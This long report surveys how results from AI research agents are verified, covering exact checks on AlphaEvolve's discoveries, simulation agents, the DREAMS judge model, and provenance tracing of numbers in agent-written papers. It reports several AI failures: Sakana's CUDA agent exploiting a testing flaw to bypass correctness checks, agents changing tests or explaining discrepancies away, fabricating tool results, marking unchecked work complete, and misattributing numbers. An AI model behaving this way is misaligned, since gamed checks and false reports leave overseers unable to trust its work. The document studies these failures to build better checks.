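One remedy is to allow only objects that a finite test can check completely. For a related overlap problem, AlphaEvolve proposed step functions, which are constant on each of 600 equal intervals. The score depends on the maximum of a curve that measures how much the function overlaps with a shifted mirror image of itself. For a step function, this curve consists of straight lines, so its maximum is at one of the 1,201 points where the lines begin or end. A test can find the maximum by evaluating the curve at all of these points. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now use step functions for their first problem too.

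Exact arithmetic avoids rounding. A program can store one third as the pair of whole numbers 1 and 3 instead of 0.333…, but calculations become slower as the whole numbers grow. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point test, which they call "leaky", with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a set of bounds on how densely spheres can fill space, they needed extra digits and exact fractions to get a usable test. A sensible compromise is to search with the fast test and check any apparent record with the exact one.

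Novikov and colleagues used an exact test for matrix multiplication from the start. A method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices is a table of coefficients, and it is correct only if 4,096 equations hold. The test rounds every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring the table, so a table that works only approximately fails unless rounding makes it exact. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex matrices that takes 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

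In interval arithmetic, the program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and always rounds them outwards, so the true value lies between them. With three decimals, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and multiplying that by three gives 0.999 to 1.002. If the whole interval for a distance lies above 2, the distance is certainly greater than 2. If the interval contains 2, the test is inconclusive and has to be repeated with more digits. More digits don't help if the distance is exactly 2, which is common when spheres touch.

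Georgiev and colleagues searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere over which certain functions have the same average as over the whole sphere. They accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸, which makes it a very good candidate but not a proven solution. They suggest that a further program could prove that an exact solution lies nearby, but they left that to future work.

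After repairing a test, the user should rescore the whole database, because invalid programs may already have served as starting points for others. This requires a log of every program, the object it produced and the version of the test that scored it.

A surprising score can also be correct. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly when an inequality about polynomials holds, but AlphaEvolve's results contradicted them. They had overlooked the consequences of one condition, that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. The results led them to conjecture two new inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

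### 593 spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

If the spheres have radius 1, the centres of the outer ones lie at distance 2 from the middle, and two of them overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. Calculating such centres usually involves square roots, which a computer has to round. Novikov and colleagues avoid the rounding by giving 593 points with whole-number coordinates, each marking the direction in which to place a sphere. None of the points is the origin, and no two are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin.

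To see why this is enough, write |x| for the length of x (its distance from the origin) and x·y for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For any two of the points,

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y ≥ max(|x|², |y|²).

Rearranging gives

2x·y ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x||y|,

which means that the two directions are at least 60 degrees apart. Two centres at distance 2 from the middle, in directions at least 60 degrees apart, are at least 2 apart from each other. The spheres therefore don't overlap.

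The same test works in three dimensions. There are 12 points that have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). They all have squared length 2, and the squared distance between any two is at least 2, so 12 spheres fit. The test must exclude the origin because (0, 0, 0) has squared distance 2 from each of these points, so without that condition the test would accept 13 spheres, which is impossible.

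The 593 points form 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs. For each pair, a program subtracts the 11 coordinates, squares the differences, adds them up and compares the total with the largest squared length. This takes fewer than six million operations, all on whole numbers, and a laptop finishes them in seconds.

The program must also store those whole numbers exactly. Suppose two points both have squared length 10¹⁶ + 1 and the squared distance between them is 10¹⁶. They are slightly too close together, but floating-point arithmetic rounds both values to 10¹⁶, so the pair passes. Python's integers grow as needed, but in some other languages a large integer can overflow and produce a wrong value without warning.

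The check uses only the points, so it shows whether the arrangement is valid regardless of how AlphaEvolve found it. Outsiders couldn't repeat the search. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noted in a review that nobody outside Google could yet use AlphaEvolve. But anyone could download the 593 points and test them. Other developers have since built similar systems, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source one matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

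A small tolerance in an automatic test can let an invalid result through. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) describes a near miss in an attempt to fit 842 spheres around a central sphere of the same size in 12 dimensions. The dot product of the unit vectors pointing to any two spheres must not exceed 0.5, and the worst pair reached 0.5009. The centres of those two spheres are about 1.998 apart instead of the required 2, so a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted the arrangement as a new record.

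The check doesn't show that 593 is the maximum. The best upper limit in late 2025 was 868, and ruling out a 594th sphere would take a proof of impossibility, like the certificates that solvers produce. The record may also now be higher than 593. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) cites several newer papers on kissing numbers and one on discoveries by groups of AI agents. A larger arrangement would set a new record, but this one would still be valid. *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions* (2026) comes with its 11,948 points and the scripts for checking them, so a reader can test all 71 million pairs.

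### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a similar loop to write fast programs for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). These programs are called kernels but are unrelated to Lean's kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's main claim, a speedup of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard AI library. The claimed median speedup was much smaller, at 1.52 times on the tasks that the system had improved.

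Outsiders who ran the code couldn't reproduce the large speedups. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle mistake in the original code. Sakana AI then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing program, which let some of the generated code bypass the correctness check.

The test didn't keep its data and checks separate enough from the program it was testing, so a program could pass without doing the calculation correctly. Skipping work also makes a program faster, so the loop favoured programs it should have rejected. The speedups were wrong mainly because the correctness check had failed, and a more precise timer would not have helped.

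The company responded by building a new benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) explains that the benchmark tests each program from several starting states and on several kinds of input. The benchmark can test both the forward pass, which produces a neural network's output, and the backward pass, which is needed for training. Varied inputs make it harder for a program to succeed by exploiting one particular test, but buyers still need measurements from someone else because the company that builds the agent also wrote the benchmark.

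A program that gives correct answers may still not be what the user wanted. *CudaForge* (2025) reports that another system, CUDA-L1, often returned PyTorch's official implementations instead of writing optimised code. Those implementations pass a correctness test, so the overseer also has to check which functions the program calls.

### Measuring speed again

The benchmarks from 2026 suggest that researchers now take these problems seriously, although the benchmarks alone don't show how often current agents exploit a test. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites AgentKernelArena, which tests how well an agent's GPU optimisations generalise, and Nvidia's leaderboard for SOL-ExecBench, which compares GPU programs with the limits of the hardware (SOL stands for "speed of light"). *CANN Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to another type of AI chip, and its references include a paper on hacks and defences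 in automatic GPU programming.

Comparing a program's reported speed with the hardware's limits can expose an impossible result without another measurement. Suppose a program has to read one gigabyte from a GPU's main memory and write one gigabyte back, and the memory can move two terabytes a second. The program needs at least one millisecond. If the benchmark reports a tenth of a millisecond, the program skipped some of the work or the timer was wrong. The 0.411 exposed AlphaEvolve's impossible scores in the same way. The comparison can't confirm a plausible speed, though, so a report of two milliseconds could still be wrong.

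Google's speed measurements for AlphaEvolve had better safeguards. In one case, AlphaEvolve could change only how a matrix calculation divides its work into blocks, so its edits couldn't alter the mathematical operation. Novikov and colleagues collected input sizes from real users, let AlphaEvolve optimise on half of them and tested the result on the other half. The average speedup was 23%. In another case, AlphaEvolve edited GPU code for attention, a central calculation in transformers, and made it 32% faster. The system compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

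Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A simulator scored candidate rules on past workloads, and the best one also outperformed the existing rule on recent workloads that were not used in the search. Google then measured the new rule in its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These results are more credible than a score from the search itself, but Google made all the measurements, and outsiders can't repeat them.

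For a GPU program, someone other than the developer should compile the final code on a separate machine and generate new inputs after the code can no longer change. A separate process should calculate the reference answers so the program can't read them. The timer has to run until the GPU has finished, because a GPU can accept a task and return control before completing it. The log should include the hardware, software versions, inputs and time of every run. It should also include the version of PyTorch used for comparison, because a slow baseline can make a program look fast.

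### Exact checks and repeated measurements

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that mathematical discoveries made by AI need either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify them. The table divides the results above in a similar way.

| Claim | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 593 spheres don't overlap | Compare all 175,528 pairs in whole numbers | Whether more spheres would fit |
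| A method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices correctly | Check all 4,096 equations exactly | Whether it is fast on a real computer |
| A step function achieves a certain score | Calculate the curve exactly at all 1,201 points | Whether another function does better |
| A smooth function is never negative | Use interval arithmetic, or a grid with a proven limit on the slope | Cases where the function touches zero |
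| A GPU program gives correct answers | Test it on new inputs, or prove it correct for all inputs | After tests alone, every other input |
| A GPU program is faster | Measure it on separate equipment with unseen inputs | Other hardware, software and workloads |

An exact check covers only the object it tests, so a claim about a trend across larger objects needs a separate argument. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for sets of numbers with few different sums and few different products. With primes of around a billion, it found sets that did slightly better than the known growth rate would suggest. They analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the sets' relatively small size and would be negligible for very large sets.

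## Agents that run materials and engineering simulations

Agents now set up physics simulations from a request in plain words, run them and report the results. Anyone can confirm exactly that AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres don't overlap, but even a flawless simulation gives only an approximation, so its result is harder to check. The program divides space into small cells, and often time into small steps, and replaces the equations of physics with arithmetic on the values in each cell.

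Some mistakes crash the program, but others, which *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls silent errors, let it finish with plausible output. Suppose a user asks for time steps of 2 femtoseconds in a simulation of moving atoms (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent sets 1 femtosecond, the run takes longer but is still valid, whereas if it sets 3, the run finishes normally but the thermodynamics is wrong.

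### Why a finished simulation is not yet evidence

A run can end before its answer has settled. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a simulation of turbulent flow around a cube that ran to completion. The average drag had levelled off, but the sideways forces on the cube were swinging more and more widely, so anyone who checked only the drag would have accepted the run. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents using scientific software, one agent declared a flow task done while its solver was still running.

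The cells can also be too large. A grid with cells a centimetre wide can't represent a layer of slow air a millimetre thick along a wall, but the solver will usually still run without an error message.

An agent may also choose equations that don't fit the problem. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a GPT model that used the Boussinesq approximation for a problem with temperature differences of 970 K. That approximation is valid only when a fluid's density barely changes. The user needed three more prompts to get suitable equations.

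Engineers use verification and validation to rule out such failures. Verification means showing that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means showing that those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. An unsettled run or a coarse grid is a verification problem, while a misapplied approximation is a validation problem.

Verification often starts with problems whose answers are known. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes agents whose structural solver must first pass ten standard cases. Where a textbook solution exists, as for a simple beam, the error must be below 1%. These cases test the solver, but the agent can still specify the wrong beam in the solver's input. Validation requires real-world measurements, which often don't exist for the design in question.

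### Halving the grid spacing

When no exact answer is available, an agent can repeat the simulation on finer grids. For example, it can calculate a drag coefficient three times, halving the spacing between grid points each time.

| Spacing | Result | Change from the previous grid | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.925 | – | 0.048 |
| h/2 | 0.961 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| h/4 | 0.970 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

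On a fine enough grid, the result usually follows

f(h) ≈ F + C·hᵖ,

where F is the value that an infinitely fine grid would give, C is a constant, and p is the order of convergence. Each halving then divides the error by 2ᵖ, and it divides the change between grids by the same factor. Here the change fell from 0.036 to 0.009, a factor of 4, so p = 2. Further halvings would add 0.009/4, 0.009/16 and so on, which sum to 0.003. The limit is therefore about 0.973, and the finest grid is off by about 0.3%.

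This check exposes a grid that is too coarse. It can also reveal a programming mistake. If a method should converge at second order but shows p = 1, it probably has a fault, perhaps in how it treats the walls. Three results are weak evidence, though, because the formula has three unknowns and so fits any three results whose changes shrink steadily. A fourth grid would test the fit, and here it should give about 0.972. The estimate of p is also so sensitive to rounding that keeping only three decimals in the results can move it anywhere between about 1.8 and 2.2.

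Refinement can't detect a wrong input or a misapplied approximation. If the agent enters the wrong viscosity, for example, the results converge just as smoothly, but to the wrong limit.

The second grid also has to be much finer than the first. In *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the agents refine the grid by about 10% near walls and 5% elsewhere, and call for a fuller study if a result changes by more than 5%. Reducing the spacing of the coarsest grid in the table by 10% would change the drag by about 1%, even though the drag on that grid is off by 5%. With a second-order method, a result could be off by a quarter and still pass the 5% test.

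### DREAMS, an agent for quantum-mechanical calculations

*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Michigan that runs density functional theory, a method that calculates a material's energy from the distribution of its electrons. A supervising agent plans the study, one worker agent prepares and analyses the calculations, and another submits them to a computing cluster. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

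The main equivalent of grid spacing in these calculations is a cutoff, which limits how much fine detail in the electrons' waves the program can represent. The agent proposes a range of cutoffs, and the physics program calculates the energy at each. Ordinary code then picks the lowest cutoff whose energy is within a set distance of the energy at the highest cutoff, typically a thousandth of an electronvolt (eV) per atom. If even the second-highest cutoff falls outside that distance, the code doesn't pick one. The language model therefore affects only which cutoffs get tested.

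In the first benchmark, agents calculate the spacing of atoms in 27 crystals. DREAMS calculates the energy of each crystal at several sizes, fits a curve and finds the size with the lowest energy. Its results differed from a human expert's by an average of 0.36% to 1.00%, depending on the type of crystal. This is an easy test for agents. Two rival systems, MDCrow and ChemGraph, got the same result as DREAMS for lithium when given the same model and physics tools.

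The second, much harder benchmark is to calculate how much more strongly a carbon monoxide molecule binds to a platinum surface in the hollow between three atoms than on top of one. DREAMS found a difference of 0.1078 eV, and the expert found 0.108 eV. With another functional (an approximate formula for part of the electrons' energy), DREAMS found 0.318 eV and the expert found 0.320 eV.

But in experiments, the molecule sits on top of an atom, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can repeat an expert's calculation that gives the wrong site. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this level of theory can't resolve the disagreement with experiment. They also had DREAMS estimate the uncertainty with 2,000 variants of a functional. The preference for the hollow was 0.12 eV with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, which puts zero more than ten standard deviations away. The variants come from a single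 family of approximations and can share its errors, so the small standard deviation doesn't make the result nearly certain.

### A right answer from failed steps

The researchers ran DREAMS on the platinum problem with and without a set of checks on the agents' numbers. They divided the work into 26 essential steps.

| System | Essential steps that succeeded | Difference from the expert | Tokens |
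|---|---|---|---|
| MDCrow | 23% | No result | – |
| ChemGraph | 46% | 389% | 3.0 million |
| DREAMS without checks | 81% | 0.2% | 1.8 million |
| DREAMS with checks | 100% | 0.1% | 23.9 million |

Without the checks, DREAMS got an answer within 0.2% of the expert's, although about a fifth of the steps had failed. The tests for the thickness of the platinum slab and the empty space above it never converged, so the agent picked settings that seemed reasonable. The answer is a difference between several energies, and their errors partly cancelled. An overseer who compared only the final number with the expert's would have approved the run. On a new problem, there would be no expert value to compare with, and the errors might not cancel.

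A revised version of the paper includes these checks and reports the results above. The University of Michigan's web page about the project, *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, is out of date in describing them as still in development and outside the published paper. An early version of DREAMS without the checks invented numbers, did arithmetic without a tool and reused results that were no longer valid.

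For every parameter, the agent must state why it chose that value and what the calculation is for. For parameters that people have marked as sensitive, it must also link the value to the stored result it came from, and ordinary code confirms that the source exists and the values match. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviews each call before it runs. When the agent reports a number, the judge follows the links back and reviews every parameter that contributed to it.

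In the platinum study, the first series of cutoffs ended at 80 rydbergs (a unit of energy) without converging. The agent tried to record 80 as the result anyway. The checks rejected this but allowed the agent to use 80 provisionally in other tests. A longer series later converged at 95, and the agent repeated the tests that depended on the cutoff.

The empty space above the surface caused more trouble because nobody had tested its width. The agent argued that it had used the same width throughout, and the judge let the calculation run. When the judge later reviewed the final report with the whole chain in view, it rejected the value. The agent then ran the missing test, which showed that the original width had been fine. The test provided evidence for a value that had been right by luck or habit. The episode also shows that an agent's stated reason is only a claim, and that a judge may accept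 it because it is persuasive.

The researchers tested the judge on 145 cases, of which 62 were sound and 83 contained a planted flaw. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 approved five of the flawed cases and objected to two of the sound ones. The researchers had tuned the judge's rules on the same cases, so it will probably do worse on new ones. All five models they tried as judges came from Anthropic.

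The checks cover where a number came from and how the agent calculated it, but not whether the physics is right. They can also miss a sensitive parameter that isn't on the list. If the checking software stops working, the calculation still goes ahead, so the log has to show that the judge gave a verdict on each call.

### How often agents miss their own errors

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured how often agents submit faulty solvers. They set 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a standard method for calculating how structures bend and vibrate. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent systems, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) gave wrong results on hidden test inputs.

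The agents' own tests missed these errors. In 73% of the 249 cases, the tests covered too few situations. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver then failed on a distorted shape. In 70%, the agent relied on checking general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. In 29%, the tests contained the same mistake as the program. In 12%, the agent found a discrepancy but changed the test or explained the result away. These shares are approximate because AI judges assigned the categories, and the first three judges fully agreed on only 104 cases.

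Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a second agent that could run the program but not read its source code. Six of 85 programs were wrong when GPT-6 Astra wrote them and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, and ten were wrong when the models swapped roles. When each model had written its programs in one go without running them, Astra got 15 wrong and Fable got 11 wrong. A separate tester therefore seems to have helped Astra a lot and Fable hardly at all.

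Oza and colleagues tested whether a language model can recognise a bad simulation from its records. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, 36 recorded states of flow simulations. They had altered one entry in 18 of these, for example to show that the solver had not completed. The model saw the measurements but not the results of the system's fixed checks, so only 13 of the alterations were visible to it. It accepted 12 of those 13 faulty states every time they asked, usually because the run had reached its planned end time.

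When the model also saw the results of the checks, it accepted none of the faulty states. A fixed rule with no language model did equally well. The instructions differed between the two set-ups, all the planted faults were in one type of flow, and a stronger model might have noticed more of them. Even so, one line of code can reject a state marked "solver completed: false", so there is little reason to leave that decision to a language model.

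Fixed checks have bugs too. One of theirs mistook a normal start-up message for a fatal error and rejected a healthy run.

Checking images of the flow is a weaker safeguard. Somasekharan and colleagues had a model inspect images from 16 simulations with planted faults, and it flagged 14. But it also flagged all four sound simulations, so the 14 detections are weak evidence that it can tell faulty simulations from sound ones. The two it missed were simulations that the researchers had cut short, changing the planned end time to match.

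Such checks are still needed with stronger models. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed eight times in total on the flow tasks in *OSWorld-Science*, and each time the solver had already run on both required grids.

### Setting a tolerance before a rerun

A rerun on another machine rarely gives exactly the same digits. Splitting a sum among 64 processors instead of 16 changes the order in which the numbers are added, which changes the rounding. Compilers and mathematical libraries also rearrange calculations. Because of these rounding differences, a solver that stops once its answer is within a set tolerance may stop one iteration earlier or later. In a simulation of turbulent flow, tiny differences grow until the two runs show different eddies at any moment, although their long-term averages should still agree.

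Comparing hashes would therefore reject many valid reruns. Identical results can also indicate an error. In a study produced by AI CFD Scientist, two runs with supposedly new settings matched an earlier run bit for bit, most likely because the new settings never reached the solver.

The overseer needs a tolerance that is larger than the harmless variation and smaller than any difference that matters. They can estimate the harmless variation by running one case on a few machines and processor counts. In the drag example, a tolerance of 0.01 would be too loose, because someone could rerun the middle grid by mistake, get 0.961 instead of 0.970, and pass. A tolerance of 0.0001 would catch that mistake and should leave plenty of room for rounding differences if the flow is steady and the solver is well converged.

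The tolerance also has to apply to the right quantity. The platinum result is a difference of about 0.1 eV between total energies that are far larger, so agreement within 0.1% on each total would not confirm the difference. GPT-5.6 Luna made a similar mistake in one of the finite element tasks by allowing an error larger than the structure's expected movement, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed.

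Anyone who sets a limit after seeing the results can choose one that the results meet. In one session with CFD Forge, a user asked whether a supersonic flow result depended on the grid. The agent refined the grid from 4,032 to 16,128 cells, found both runs healthy and proposed accepting the result. The system refused and returned "inconclusive" because nobody had set a limit on how much the answer could change. Oza and colleagues set the limit for the cube's sideways forces only after they had the data, so their rejection of the cube run is weaker evidence that the check works.

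### What AiiDA records

AiiDA is an open-source system that materials scientists use to run calculations and record their provenance. For each calculation, it stores the atomic structure, the numerical settings, the program and computer used, the resources requested and the output files it retrieves. It also links every result to the calculation that produced it and every calculation to its inputs, so a user can trace a final number back to the first structure. These links form a graph much like those of PROV, a general standard for provenance. The inputs can't change once AiiDA has stored them, so another researcher can load them and submit the same calculation again.

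Logs often don't identify exactly which version of the physics program ran. For software installed on a cluster, AiiDA normally stores the program's location, not a copy. If an administrator later installs a new version in the same place, a rerun will use the new version. The log should therefore also include either the version number and a hash of the program file, or a container holding the whole software environment.

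Systems like AiiDA record what an agent did but, as Wang and colleagues point out, don't judge whether it was scientifically valid.

A log can also leave out the information needed to trace a result. The documentation of Crystalyse, another materials agent, includes a record of a sample session. The record's summary lists one tool call, which generated 16 crystal structures, and gives no energy for any of them, but the agent's answer reports a formation energy of −4.5365 eV per atom. The logger may have missed the calculation, but an auditor couldn't tell from the summary whether that happened or the agent made up the number.

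## Research reports whose numbers do not match the runs behind them

The formation energy in the Crystalyse session was a single number with no recorded calculation to support it. An agent that writes a research paper may report more than a hundred numbers from dozens of runs, and most readers never open the code or the result files. Before relying on one of those numbers, an auditor needs to know whether the run happened and whether it produced the number.

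### Did the run happen?

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often language models report tool results without having used a tool. Thirteen models did 50 or 200 tasks each, with simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. The paper counts a session as fabricated tool use if no tool returned anything and the final answer still reports a result or action that would have required a tool. "It is 31 °C in Mumbai" would count if the model never queried the weather tool, but a refusal, an empty answer or a promise to check the weather would not.

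The share of fabricated sessions ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged. The judge flagged 65.5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's sessions.

The harness caused much of the problem. The models wrote plain text in which one kind of line requested a tool and another gave the final answer. If a model wrote both at once, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. This explains 462 of the 469 sessions in which a proprietary model used no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of sessions with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how the same models behave in other software. Current models are also much stronger than these.

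Simulated tools do not seem to be the cause. Four OpenAI models did 80 other tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and file access. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.6 to +1.2 percentage points, within the ten-point margin that Gurram had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a fabrication rate 8.8 points lower when the tools were real.

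Checks that examine only the final answer can miss fabrication. One common check, which looks for words from a reference text, accepted 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, although the model had run no tool in 94% of the tasks. Gurram's program, which compares the tool calls, their inputs and the reported values with what the simulator returns, accepted 5.6% of the same answers.

A run can also use the wrong input. In some sessions, Gurram replaced one input to the agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of sessions with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran normally, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents could have noticed the problem in the tool's reply, but they rarely repeated the call. An auditor could find the substitution in the log, which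 contains both the input the model wrote and the input the tool received.

Coding agents can also mark work as finished without checking it first. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) analysed 45 sessions of one Intel developer with a coding agent. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), no check ran between the last edit and the mark, although compiling the code, running the edited script or opening the page in a browser would have counted. Some items were probably checked later. They estimate that 23.4% of the requests that led to code changes ended with no check after the last edit.

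Their program detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so some of the other items may rest on failed checks. However, the developer may have tested some of the work manually. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a starker example with an external test. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

A log should also record the outcome of each request. In the Intel sessions, 40 of the agent's 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would show them as done. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since Khan and K S fitted more than five months of activity into 15 megabytes. Secrets are a bigger problem, because the raw transcripts of 16 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access tokens. The logging software should remove such strings before it stores anything.

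### A real number from the wrong run

Suppose an agent compares a new method with a baseline, running each twice with different seeds (starting values for the random number generator).

| Run | Method | Seed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | 1 | 0.144 |
| B | Baseline | 2 | 0.152 |
| C | New method | 1 | 0.118 |
| D | New method | 2 | 0.134 |

The agent then reports a mean error of 0.118 for the new method and 0.152 for the baseline. Both values are real, but each comes from a single run. The true means are 0.126 and 0.148, so the paper overstates the improvement by more than 50%.

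Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, use the term misattribution for reported numbers that do not match the runs behind them. They studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. The benchmark's developers released every agent's working directory along with its paper. The developers' judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Submissions usually failed because the paper did not match the work. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. The judge almost never found results that an agent had written directly into the code.

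Two of the researchers then checked numbers from 18 submissions against the files. Of 211 reported results, 158 came from the right source, 47 appeared in the files only under another description, and six did not appear at all. The sample deliberately included many easily traced numbers. After adjusting for that, roughly a quarter to a third of the results lacked proper support, and 81% of those were in the files under another description.

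In one paper, the agent reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the result of its proposed method. In another, it reported a standard deviation as an error. In others, it presented the result of one seed as an average, as with the 0.118 above.

### Why searching for the number fails

Searching the result files for each number in the paper is an obvious automatic check, but it can pass wrong numbers and fail correct ones. In the example, 0.118 appears in the results of run C and 0.152 in those of run B, so both incorrect means would pass. The correct mean, 0.126, would fail if the agent had calculated it while writing and never saved it.

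Chance matches further weaken the search. If the files contain 10,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a number with three decimals will match about ten of them on average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. When they changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% still matched a value in the files.

This weakens their conclusion that agents mostly misattribute real results and seldom invent them. An invented number would usually match some unrelated value by chance, and the researchers would then have labelled it a real value from the wrong source. They gave that label to 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%), which is about the share that chance matches alone would produce.

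The individual cases are better evidence. Putting the baseline's fidelity in the wrong place looks like a mistake. But one paper gave a cost multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The multiplier could just as easily have been made up.

### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number as well as the number itself. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

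1. It collects the decimal numbers and percentages in the paper that have at least two significant digits, together with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, these are the row label, the column heading and the caption.
2. It collects every number in the result files and logs, with the file path and the label next to it. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because typing a number there doesn't show that a run produced it.
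3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number.
4. It scores each match by the words that the two contexts share, leaving out large dumps of raw data.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words attached to the entry in the files, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|).

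It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Long, generic labels score badly because they make the combined set larger.

The decoys keep the surrounding words but move the last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. For 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy finds an entry that scores as well as the real number's best match, the match could easily be a coincidence. The program calculates

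p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as well) / 11

and certifies the number only if s is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With no such decoy p is about 0.09, and with one it is 0.18, so a single good decoy is enough to block certification.

One sentence from the study gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The entry scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program didn't certify it.

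The four runs in the table illustrate an error that the decoys can catch. Suppose the agent copies from the wrong row and gives the new method's mean error as 0.152. The paper describes this number with the words "new", "method", "mean" and "error", while run B is labelled "baseline", "seed", "2" and "error". The two sets share one word out of seven, so the score is 1/√(7 · 4), or about 0.19, which is high enough to count as a match. But the decoy 0.144 matches run A with the same score, so the program withholds its certificate.

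The original mistake receives a certificate because the number 0.118 shares three words with run C, which gives a score of 3/√(6 · 4), or about 0.61, and none of its decoys matches anything. If the agent had saved the mean under a clear label, the decoy 0.126 would have matched it with a higher score and blocked the certificate. Agents should therefore save every summary figure they calculate. Recording which run produced each value, as provenance graphs do, would be better still, because nobody would have to infer it from words.

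### How well the tracing works

The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On papers that the researchers had set aside until the method was final, 27 of the 29 certified results were traceable. The word score alone also reached 92%, so the decoys did not change this precision. But when numbers were deliberately altered to make them wrong, the program certified 18.9% of them with the word score alone and 1.3% with the decoy test.

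The drawback is that the program certified only about 23% of all results in the set-aside papers and about a third of the traceable ones. Most of the results it did not certify were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). In many of these cases, a log line or a vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the right one. An auditor should therefore send uncertified numbers to a person and not count them as errors.

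Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the program seemed to find the same share of traceable numbers for every agent. But a program that finds a third of the traceable numbers could not certify 76% of any agent's numbers, so it must find a much larger share in Astra's papers. Some of the gap probably comes from Astra's clearer file labels and simpler sentences.

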